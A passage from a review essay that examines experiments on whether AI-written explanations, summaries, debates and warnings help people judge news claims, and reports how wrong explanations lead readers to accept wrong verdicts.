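One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model predicted "false" with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a misquotation. The original text said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation was harder to follow. It listed phrases that agreed or conflicted, and one of its three points was that "expended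 to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim.

The researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true or false. In early trials, people concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question. They asked participants to imagine that their job was to publish fact-checks, and gave them five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

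| Share of predictions that participants used | Verdict and certainty only | With verdict explanation | With uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong predictions | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Gap in percentage points | 37 | 37 | 39 |

The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. People who saw a verdict explanation used slightly more of both the right and the wrong predictions, as they would if the text were mildly persuasive, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

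The model's certainty made more difference than its explanations. Participants used 63% of high-certainty predictions and 47% of low-certainty ones. Relying on certainty is generally sensible, but in this experiment the researchers had deliberately varied certainty and correctness separately.

The experiment measured whether people would use a prediction, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones. Someone who chose "do more research" for a wrong prediction may have spotted the mistake or just been cautious. Choosing it for a correct prediction takes extra time but does not lead anyone to believe something false. The percentages therefore cannot go into the accuracy calculation above.

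The explanations may have made so little difference because people without one could find much of the same information in the documents. Of this group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those with a verdict explanation and 55% of those with an uncertainty explanation. Nearly all the written comments from the group without explanations mentioned using the documents. The experiment therefore shows how much an explanation adds to a label that comes with its evidence. An explanation might add more on social media, where a label often appears alone.

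### Explanations by people, presented as a machine's

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested 406 online crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items, rating each one before and after seeing a score from a simulated AI system. The score was badly wrong for two items, presenting one true item as fake and one fake item as true.

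One group saw only the score with basic details such as the source and date. A second group also saw highlighted passages and a measure of how hard the text was to read. A third saw the score with a short explanation written by a person, drawing on sources such as the summaries that open Snopes articles. The researchers used human-written explanations to test what an ideal system might produce. A machine's explanations could be worse, so the experiment tested explanations under favourable conditions.

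Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 before they saw the system's output to 0.82 afterwards. This is higher than the system's own accuracy of 0.75, so the crowdworkers must have rejected some of its mistakes or kept some of their own correct judgements. The journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. These averages combine all three versions of the system, including the one without explanations, so they show that the system's output helped crowdworkers but not whether the written explanations did.

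Schmitt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' accuracy. They do not report a direct test of this, which would compare crowdworkers who saw explanations with crowdworkers who saw only the score. Instead, they compare crowdworkers with journalists within each version:

| Version | p-value for the gap between journalists and crowdworkers |
|---|---|
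| Score only | 0.06 |
| Score with highlights | 0.02 |
| Score with written explanation | 0.32 |

A difference is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The researchers take the lack of a significant gap in the bottom row as a sign that explanations brought laypeople close to expert level. But the gap was not significant with the score alone either. Each version also had a different group of at most about ten journalists, so a gap could disappear because a few journalists in one group did badly.

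Crowdworkers and journalists both followed the system's two wrong scores less than its correct ones, but their accuracy on those items still fell after they saw the system's output. Crowdworkers followed the wrong scores more than journalists did. The researchers attribute "blind trust" partly to the written explanations, but their analysis of the wrong scores combines all three versions, so a bare score may have misled people just as much.

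*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion than the first paper: explanations do not consistently improve performance and can lead to overconfidence. The two papers almost certainly share the same participants, so the different conclusion probably does not come from a new experiment. Both start with 600 people, exclude 167 and analyse 406 crowdworkers, and several of their statistical results for the crowdworkers' ratings are identical to the last digit.

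The 2025 paper adds a comparison between the versions. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, for both crowdworkers and journalists, but individual results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the explanations left more room for personal interpretation. They do not report a significance test for the accuracy differences or a measure of how confident people were in their answers. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment, with a possible accuracy benefit that the researchers did not test directly.

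### Warnings that are never wrong

Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, compared a warning with an explanation and checked whether the effect lasted. They analysed answers from 215 Americans, who each judged four true and four false claims from PolitiFact. Participants first rated the claims without help, then saw them again. Depending on the group, the false claims now had no label, a stop sign with a warning, or the same stop sign with a one-sentence explanation by GPT-4 instead of the warning. Participants rated all eight claims again immediately afterwards, and once more at least a day later.

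GPT-4's sentences followed a fixed pattern, stating what change would have made the claim correct. For the oil-spill claim, such a sentence might be "If we were to say that America's largest well blowout, instead of its last major spill, was in 1969, the claim would be correct." This identifies the error but gives no evidence for the correction. The researchers chose the pattern because an earlier experiment had found it more effective than a summary of the evidence. They also checked every sentence by hand, so no participant saw a faulty one.

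| Share of answers that were correct | Before | Straight after | About a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims** | | | |
| No fact-check | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Warning | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| Explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| **True claims, which never carried a fact-check** | | | |
| No fact-check | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| Warning | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| Explanation | 35% | 44% | 40% |

The warning and the explanation both greatly improved readers' judgements of false claims. The group that saw neither did not improve, so the gains did not come from seeing the claims again. The explanation did better than the warning by five points immediately afterwards and three points a day later, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

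On true claims, people who saw the plain warning improved more than those who saw explanations, perhaps because they worked out that a claim without a stop sign was probably true. Across all eight claims, half of which were true, average accuracy was 62% with the warning and 60.5% with the explanation straight afterwards, and 57.5% and 54.5% a day later. Hsu and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, and it may be due to chance, but these averages give no reason to think that the explanation was better overall.

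They had expected the explanation's effect to last longer because it gave people a reason to remember. They suggest that the red stop sign may have drawn attention away from the small text beside it, so that many people saw the explanation as just another warning. The result may also differ after a week. Because the explanation replaced the warning text, the experiment does not show what would happen if readers saw both.

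Drolsbach and colleagues also replaced the label with text, but their notes contained reasons and often linked to sources. Participants rated the posts and also how much they trusted the fact-checks, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Community notes averaged 0.63, expert flags 0.59 and community flags 0.57. The extra trust in the notes probably came from the explanation and not from who wrote it, since participants trusted flags from ordinary users slightly less than flags from experts.

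This held for both political camps, though not equally. After adjusting for differences between participants and posts, the researchers estimated that replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters and 2.3 points among Trump supporters when the misleading post suited their own politics. But the notes outperformed expert flags by about 2.5 points in both camps on how misleading the posts seemed.

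The notes were a favourable sample, because users of X with differing viewpoints had rated them all helpful. A typical note, or one written by a language model, might be less effective. The fact-checks also appeared only on misleading posts. Similarly, the warnings in Hsu and colleagues' experiment appeared only on false claims, so someone who obeyed every warning without thinking would have judged all those claims correctly. Experiments of this kind can show that an explanation is persuasive, but not whether it would help people to resist a wrong label.

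### Explaining the system instead of the claim

Some explanations describe how the system reached its label, with little or nothing about the evidence. In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation of this kind in three online experiments with a total of 2,692 Americans. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19, half of them fake. Every fake item carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some people also saw a bar chart of the system's scores, from 1 to 5, for the item's content, its source and the comments beneath it. The chart contained no facts about COVID-19 and cited no document contradicting the story.

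In the first experiment, a bar chart showed how credible each of the three features was. The chart did not significantly change how accurate people thought the fake news was, but it made them rate the real news as less accurate, even though the real news had no chart or warning. The researchers suspect that people learned from the charts what to look for, applied it to the real news, and concluded that the system had missed some fakes.

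The second experiment added a version with red bars that measured how false each feature was. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average accuracy ratings were:

| | Warning only | With blue "credible" chart | With red "false" chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Real news | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.33 |
| Difference | 2.31 | 2.19 | 2.44 |

The red chart lowered belief in fake news. It also seemed to lower belief in real news, though not significantly, and it did not significantly change how well people told the two apart. So the chart may have made people somewhat more suspicious in general.

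The red charts reduced belief in the fake news more than the blue charts did, even though their scores were weaker evidence against it. Each chart combined two low scores with one high score, such as 1, 2 and 4. On a blue chart, these scores meant that the item was mostly not credible. On a red chart, they meant that it was mostly not very false. People probably responded more to the colour and the word "false" than to what the scores meant.

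In the third experiment, Seo and colleagues told people before each half of the news items whether the system was reliable or likely to make many mistakes. People who saw only the warning believed the fake news less when told the system was reliable, but the description made no such difference to people who also saw a chart. By then most people recognised the fake news, which scored only 2.15 on average, so there was little room for improvement. In all three experiments, people trusted the system more when it gave the warning without a chart.

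An earlier study by three of the researchers found that similar charts helped people detect fake news. But as the 2024 paper acknowledges, that benefit was clear only in comparison with people who saw neither a warning nor a chart, so the warning alone might have produced it.

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2022) tested a different sort of explanation in *Do Explanations Increase the Effectiveness of AI-Crowd Generated Fake News Warnings?* According to Seo and colleagues, the explanation described in general terms how the system produced its warnings. The study measured whether people would share a story, not whether they believed it. Schmitt and colleagues report that the explanations made the warnings more effective but did not increase people's trust in them. People can decide not to share a story for reasons other than disbelief. For example, they may not want to be seen sharing something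 that carries a warning.

Explanations that highlight influential words or show similar examples are also partly about the system. Warren and colleagues cite Lim and Perrault's *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) as evidence that such explanations can lead people to rely on the system even when it is demonstrably wrong. Results like these should not count for or against evidence summaries, because a person who learns that the system rated a story's source 2 out of 5 still doesn't know what the evidence against the story is.

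### Why the results disagree

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues (2026) | 208 | Verdict and certainty, with or without an explanation; documents available to all | Using the system's prediction | No detectable difference for right or wrong predictions |
| Schmitt and colleagues (2024 and 2025) | 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists | Score alone, with highlights, or with a human-written explanation | Accuracy on news items | Highest median with written explanations, but no direct test |
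| Hsu and colleagues (2023) | 215 | Warning or one-sentence explanation by GPT-4 | Accuracy on false claims | 72% with warning, 77% with explanation; no detectable difference |
| Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) | 1,810 | Simple flag or community note | Rating of how misleading posts were | Notes raised ratings by 9.6 points, flags by 6.0 to 7.1 |
| Seo and colleagues (2024) | 2,692 in three experiments | Warning alone or with a chart of the system's scores | Belief in fake and real news | Only red charts lowered belief in fake news, in one of two experiments |

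Some of these results are compatible. Drolsbach and colleagues found a small benefit in an experiment with more than 64,000 ratings. Hsu and colleagues found no detectable difference, but they had about an eighth as many participants and could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

The number of wrong labels may explain why community notes seemed to help and the explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment did not. A text that merely makes people follow labels more closely will improve their judgements when every label is right, but will not improve them overall when half of the labels are wrong. Community notes might also help people to reject wrong labels, but the researchers who tested the notes did not include any wrong labels.

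The content of the explanations also differed greatly. A community note explains what is wrong with a post and often gives a place to check it. GPT-4's sentence in Hsu and colleagues' experiment gave a correction without support, and the bar charts gave neither a correction nor support. This may be why the notes did best on measures of belief, but the samples and scales also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

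The content of the explanations may also account for the conflicting results on trust. Written explanations raised crowdworkers' trust in Schmitt and colleagues' system, and notes raised trust in the fact-check, but bar charts lowered trust in the AI. A chart showed people that the system relied on crude cues to rate news and had rated one feature of a fake story highly credible. Someone who would have accepted a plain warning might reasonably have lost confidence in the system after seeing this.

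None of these experiments fully tests a machine-written evidence summary. A full test would compare the summary with the label alone, include wrong labels, ask people whether each claim is true, and report the results for right and wrong labels separately in each group. Warren and colleagues did all of this except ask whether the claims were true. Judging by their results, a summary helps readers tell right labels from wrong ones only slightly, if at all, when they already have the documents.

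### Finding an explanation useful

People consistently like explanations, even in experiments where their decisions hardly change. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the usefulness of verdict explanations at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for a sentence that only repeated the verdict and certainty. The difference was statistically significant, but the high score for a sentence that added no information suggests that participants rate generously.

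Participants also valued explanations of wrong predictions, rating verdict explanations 4.8 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for the repeated verdict. Yet people with verdict explanations were no better at avoiding the wrong predictions. An explanation can seem useful because it is clear and relevant, whether or not it leads to the right decision.

In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers found the system easier to understand and more useful when it gave written explanations. When asked what else they would like to know, 20% of those who had seen only the score requested an explanation of how the system arrived at it, compared with 8% of those who had already seen written explanations. These results show demand for explanations, but the researchers also cite earlier work arguing that merely providing an explanation can increase trust, whatever it contains.

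Some people use explanations critically. A participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. If some readers catch mistakes and others are persuaded by them, average accuracy can stay the same even though the explanations affect both groups.

The more people trusted the system, the more they said they used its explanations and the less they said they relied on the documents. Both links were weak, and they do not show whether trust led people to use the explanations or the explanations increased their trust. But they suggest that the people who pay most attention to an explanation may be the least inclined to check it.

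## Can a summary stand in for the evidence itself?

A summary saves time only if people read it instead of the sources. Most people in Warren and colleagues' experiment also opened the source documents, but there were only two for each claim. Someone who sees a claim on a phone will probably read less. Other researchers have therefore given some people the sources and others a summary, and compared how well each group judged the claims.

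### Ten passages or one paragraph

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia, with the aim of fooling others. Half of the claims were true, and each required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. There was no time limit, but the researchers discouraged participants from looking anything up.

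Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 16, which saw:

- the claim alone
- the claim and ten passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each
- the claim and a paragraph in which ChatGPT said whether it was true and explained why
- the claim and two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false
- the claim, the ten passages and the one-sided explanation, with citations to the passages.

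ChatGPT wrote all its texts from the same ten passages. It ran on GPT-3.5 from mid-2023, which is far weaker than current models. Its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw passages and 74% for those who also saw ChatGPT's explanation. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. On these averages, the explanation looks like an excellent substitute for the passages, but the results change when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

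| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict about two-thirds of the time, and did worse than people who had no help. Each group made only about 70 judgements on the claims with wrong explanations, so the percentages are uncertain. These claims were also harder than the rest, since even the group without help did worse on them than on the other claims.

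Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can catch such contradictions without sources, but a better model would make fewer of them.

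The experiment had no group that saw only the verdicts, so its results cannot separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations. However, anyone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%, slightly more than the people who read the explanations and judged the claims themselves.

The passages had faults too, because a program had chosen them. They contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some of that evidence was missing, both ChatGPT and the people who read the passages were less accurate. People who read passages were also more confident than people who read explanations, whether their answers were right or wrong.

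*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a newer model and a different task. The 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. Participants had either the full article, three relevant paragraphs from it, or an AI-written explanation.

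| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Answers accepted (70% were right) | 72% | 65% | 87% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations missed significantly more of the wrong answers than either other group. They also did worse than people with the full article on answers that combined several points. The experiment may have exaggerated the problem, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had actually prompted it to justify the answer.

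### A case against Neptune's moons

The two-sided texts were meant to make people less trusting. Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT the passages and asked it to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false. Readers saw both explanations and no overall verdict. L-Defense, described earlier, also writes a case for each side, but usually shows readers only the winning one.

One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. According to the supporting text, Voyager 2 flew past in 1989 and is still the only spacecraft to have visited, and Neptune has 14 known moons. There was no good case against the claim, so ChatGPT made one up. It mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had already visited. It then stated that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

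A careful reader can see that this argument fails, but other invented arguments are harder to detect. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in major league history. ChatGPT's supporting text repeated this ranking, while its opposing text gave the correct one, fifth. Both texts cited Wikipedia, and nothing in either showed which to believe.

Showing both sides instead of ChatGPT's one-sided explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when it was right. Both differences were significant. Across all the claims, accuracy with both sides shown was roughly 69%, lower than with passages or a one-sided explanation.

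In 42% of their comments, people said they had chosen the side that seemed more convincing. In another 27%, they said both texts supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it was given, which was a useful clue. A stronger model would follow the instruction better, so this clue might disappear, but such a model might also make a better case for the right answer. The experiment cannot show which change would matter more.

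Later studies also suggest that hearing both sides helps people resist wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics exam questions, not news claims. One group saw only the AI's answer, making it equivalent to a label-only group.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
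|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Of these, only the two-sided text made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But each group had just 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% is a difference of about seven judgements.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides of claims about COVID-19. They responded to each other over three rounds, and a human judge could question them. The 68 judges' accuracy rose from 63% before the debates to 70% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a side chosen at random, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%. The sessions took about 11 minutes each, so a debate would be a slow way to check a post.

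An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a poor model of a fact-checking system. In the detailed results, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as the debate. For Si and colleagues' explanations, the equivalent figure is 60%. Above these levels, a one-sided text gives higher average accuracy, although readers are still more likely to accept its mistakes.

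### Keeping the passages beside the explanation

Showing people both the passages and the explanation lets them check one against the other, but in Si and colleagues' experiment it did not significantly improve accuracy when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 43% with both, compared with 35% with the explanation alone. The paper's introduction says the combination significantly reduces over-reliance, which these results do not support. Using both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than using the passages alone.

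The combination was also not significantly better than the passages alone. Most participants said they had relied on the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right less often than people who had not seen it (43% against 54%). The explanation may still have influenced them, or the gap may be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues are more optimistic because their explanations did not lead people to use wrong predictions more. They suggest that pointing to specific parts of the evidence may make bad reasoning easier to notice. They also warn that an explanation built from cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive.

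### Summarising each source separately

A system can also shorten the sources without drawing a conclusion from them. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tested this on 120 PolitiFact statements, 20 for each of the site's six ratings. They found at least ten webpages about each statement and recruited two groups of 100 American crowdworkers. Both groups saw a list of titles and snippets, like the results of a web search. Clicking on a result opened the full page for one group and a summary of that page for the other. The workers then gave the statement one of the six ratings.

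A small version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, wrote the summaries. It was prompted to describe the document and then list at least five points relevant to the statement. One statement was that opponents of a fully elected school board in Chicago were in the "super minority". The summary of one article mentioned polls and referendums showing overwhelming support for an elected board. It also said that researchers disagree about whether elected boards produce better results, and that over 90% of American school districts have one.

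Someone explaining a verdict has to defend it and can choose whatever evidence supports it, so a wrong verdict can distort the whole explanation. Summarizing one document doesn't require defending a verdict, and if the summary contains a mistake, readers may notice that it conflicts with the other sources. But readers have to weigh the sources themselves, and in the Chicago case they have to decide how small a "super minority" must be.

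Such a summary can still be slanted. The model has to select the relevant points, and Roitero and colleagues asked in their general instructions for responses that were "positive in nature", which is an odd requirement for evidence about false statements.

| | Full webpages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who chose PolitiFact's exact rating | 31% | 31% |
| Average error, in steps on the six-point scale | 1.27 | 1.30 |
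| Mean squared error, which penalises large errors more | 3.06 | 3.27 |
| Most common rating among five workers was exactly right | 42% | 38% |
| Total time for 600 judgements | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |

Neither accuracy nor error differed significantly. The 95% interval for the average error rules out an increase of more than about 0.17 of a step from using the summaries. The summaries cut the time by 13%, which would allow about 15% more judgements in the same hours. The "nearly double" in the paper's conclusion contradicts its results.

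Workers who read summaries also agreed with each other significantly more. Roitero and colleagues see this as an advantage, but the extra agreement did not make their combined ratings more accurate. If several people read the same summary and make the same mistake, a majority vote will not remove it.

Equal accuracy does not prove that the summaries preserved everything important. Random guessing would give the exact rating 17% of the time, so 31% is a low score, and no group worked without evidence for comparison. About three-quarters of the ratings for Pants on Fire statements were too generous in both groups. Workers opened only one link per statement in about 85% of cases. Some may have only skimmed the webpage, in which case the summary replaced a skim rather than a thorough reading. That would also help explain why the summary saved so little time.

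Leaving out the verdict doesn't ensure that people look further, either. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers received a search bar and a brief of questions and answers about the claim. About 45% of those with the best briefs did not use the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it.

### A fact-check with the rating removed

Summaries written by professionals are a better test of what a text without a verdict can achieve. *Fake News and True News Assessment* (Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of experiments on "discursive evidence", meaning information that helps people judge a claim without telling them whether it is true. Copenhagen Business School (CBS) and Queen's University in Canada, where the researchers work, have both published accounts of the study.

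Smith School of Business, the business school at Queen's, describes three online experiments with American participants. Some people saw "curated" evidence, a summary from a fact-checking site with the final rating removed. Others saw "uncurated" evidence, the raw results of a search for the claim. The school's *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?* adds that the experiments used 22 claims and that the curated evidence came from PolitiFact.

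CBS's *We are poor at spotting fake news* reports about 1,300 participants. They judged 60% of the stories correctly without help and 66% with the fact-checker's text, which therefore prevented about one error in seven. The improvement was as large for stories that challenged participants' political views as for stories that suited them. The search results led some participants to the right answer and others to the wrong one, with no overall gain.

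The third experiment helps to explain why. The researchers sorted evidence into three types: helpful evidence, which directly informed people about whether the claim was true, evidence that was only related to the topic, and irrelevant evidence. Helpful evidence improved people's judgements, but the other two types could make them worse at recognising true claims. Baiyere and colleagues write that weaker evidence may shift how believable a claim seems, which improves judgements of true claims and worsens judgements of false ones, or the reverse. Background sentences that look harmless in a summary could therefore make readers less accurate.

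Doing a short word exercise about truth and lies before reading the claims made the search results more useful. CBS reports a gain of about four percentage points. One of the two Smith articles says that neither good evidence nor the exercise was enough alone, but the paper's abstract reports a general improvement from strong evidence.

Daniel Hardt, one of the researchers, suggested to CBS that people may accept a conclusion more readily when they reach it themselves. He also said earlier research shows that labels "do not work". That claim is too broad, because plain warnings worked well in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. CBS describes comparisons of the summaries with no help and with search results, but not with the same text plus its rating. The gain therefore shows that a good summary helps, but it doesn't show that removing the rating made the summary better. Even without the rating,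 the text may reveal the verdict.

### When to leave the verdict out

A summary that argues for a verdict saves the most time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, it saved 60% of the time people spent with the passages, while summaries of individual webpages saved Roitero and colleagues' workers only 13%. What readers lose is much of their ability to notice when the system is wrong, and how much this matters depends on how often that happens. If ChatGPT's verdict is right for a share *p* of claims, Si and colleagues' results imply:

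accuracy with an explanation = 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

accuracy with passages = 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

People would score the same with explanations as with passages if the system were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, assuming they responded to right and wrong verdicts as before. But people may become less careful as mistakes become rarer, and the remaining mistakes may be more convincing.

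Someone who accepted every verdict from that system would be right 95% of the time. The verdict is therefore the most valuable part for a reader who wants a quick answer from a reliable system, and leaving it out would probably do more harm than good.

A summary without a verdict makes more sense when nobody knows how reliable the system is, or when little evidence exists yet. It also suits people whose job is to judge independently. For example, crowdworkers' ratings are of little use for checking an AI system if the workers have copied its answer. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that short extracts from the source may work well here, because they saved more than a quarter of the time without making people accept more wrong answers.

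Leaving out the verdict can also help when a dispute depends on the meaning of a word. For the 1969 oil spill, a list of later blowouts with their dates and sizes would let readers decide which ones were "major". But a list limited to wells would leave out tanker accidents and broken storage tanks, and readers would have no way of knowing about the omission.

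## What happens when the summary argues for the wrong verdict?

When an automated fact-checker reaches the wrong verdict, its summary gives readers reasons to believe that verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people judged only 35% of claims correctly when the explanation they read was wrong, though the experiment had no comparison group that saw only the verdict. Other experiments have tested this risk on news claims, and two compare a wrong answer supported by an argument with a wrong answer alone.

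### A debate with the wrong winner

Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, tested explanations from ED2D, a system that stages a debate about each claim. GPT-4o plays two teams of four debaters, one arguing that the claim is true and the other that it is false. The teams give opening statements and rebuttals, then hold a free debate in which they can use evidence the system found on Wikipedia. A panel of judges, also played by GPT-4o, then scores both teams on five criteria, including factuality and quality of reasoning. The two teams' scores on each criterion add up to seven, so there is always a winner.

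One claim was that flushing a toilet with the lid open can release pathogens into the air. The "true" team cited research on the droplets that flushing produces. The "false" team replied that evidence of real-world harm was lacking. Even if that were correct, it would not make the claim false. The judges chose the "true" team.

The claims came from fact-checks that Snopes published between January and June 2025. ED2D agreed with Snopes on 203 of 252 false claims and 146 of 196 true ones. Han and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers, who each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half of the participants saw only claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half saw only claims it had misjudged. Within each half, four groups of 25 saw the claims alone, with ED2D's verdict and debate, with Snopes' explanation, or with both. The researchers warned everyone that some explanations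 might be unreliable AI text, and paid bonuses for correct answers.

| What people saw with the claim | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| ED2D and Snopes | 88.0% | 68.0% | 92.4% | 75.6% |

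When ED2D was right, its readers did much better than people who saw only the claim, though not quite as well as Snopes' readers. When it was wrong about a false claim, its readers did worse than chance. They were also more willing to share the false claims (3.55 out of 7, compared with 3.09 for people who saw only the claim).

These readers could read the full debate, including the losing team's case for the right answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments for both sides without a verdict made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Declaring a winner may remove much of that protection, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

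Also reading an accurate Snopes article did not fully offset the effect of a wrong ED2D explanation. On false claims that ED2D had called true, people who read both texts scored 68.0%, 13.2 points below people who read only Snopes. Those who read both had to decide which of two explanations with opposite verdicts to trust.

### How often the system has to be right

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate ED2D must be to help readers on average. On false claims, a correct explanation raised accuracy by 16.8 points and a wrong one lowered it by 17.6. If ED2D is right about a share *p* of false claims, then:

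average change in accuracy = 16.8*p* − 17.6(1 − *p*)

The change is zero when *p* is 17.6 ÷ 34.4, or about 51%. On true claims, readers gained 13.8 points from correct explanations and lost 16.8 from wrong ones, so the break-even point is about 55%. ED2D was well above both, at 81% for false claims and 74% for true ones. At those rates, its explanations would raise average accuracy by about 10 points on false claims and 6 on true ones.

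The system has to be more accurate to help readers who already have a good fact-check. Adding a correct ED2D explanation to Snopes' text raised readers' accuracy on false claims by only 2.4 points, while adding a wrong one lowered it by 13.2. ED2D would therefore have to be right about 85% of the time to break even on false claims, slightly above its actual rate. For true claims, the break-even rate is 67%.

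These thresholds are only illustrative. The gains and losses come from different people judging different claims, and the claims that ED2D got wrong may be unusual in other ways. Each percentage in the table is based on just 25 people. If the real gain on false claims were 12 points and the real loss 22, ED2D would have to be right 65% of the time to break even. The same calculation using Si and colleagues' results gives a break-even point of only 35%. No group in Han and colleagues' experiment saw ED2D's verdict without the debate, so the calculations also don't show how much of the gain or loss comes from the text.

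### What the average hides

Suppose 1,000 people read ED2D's explanations of 100 false claims, and ED2D is right about 81 of them. For each of those 81 claims, 168 more people reach the right answer than would have unaided, but 176 more people believe each of the other 19 claims. The net gain is about 10,000 correct answers, so the system looks like a clear success.

For the 19 claims, however, the number of believers rises from about 404 to 580, from a minority to a majority. If one of these claims is about a medicine or accuses someone of a crime, better judgements about the other 81 do not help the people it harms.

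The harm may also vary by subject. Han and colleagues found that wrong explanations lowered accuracy most for claims about politics and entertainment. Accuracy also fell more for claims about current events than for claims about general knowledge, perhaps because readers knew less that they could check the explanation against. An overall accuracy figure would not show that a system did well on old rumours but misled people about recent news.

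### Headlines that ChatGPT mislabelled or could not judge

A larger experiment found harm from wrong labels but little benefit from right ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Each group saw either no fact-checks, fact-checks by people, fact-checks by ChatGPT, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's.

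ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false and being unsure about the other 13. It often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened.

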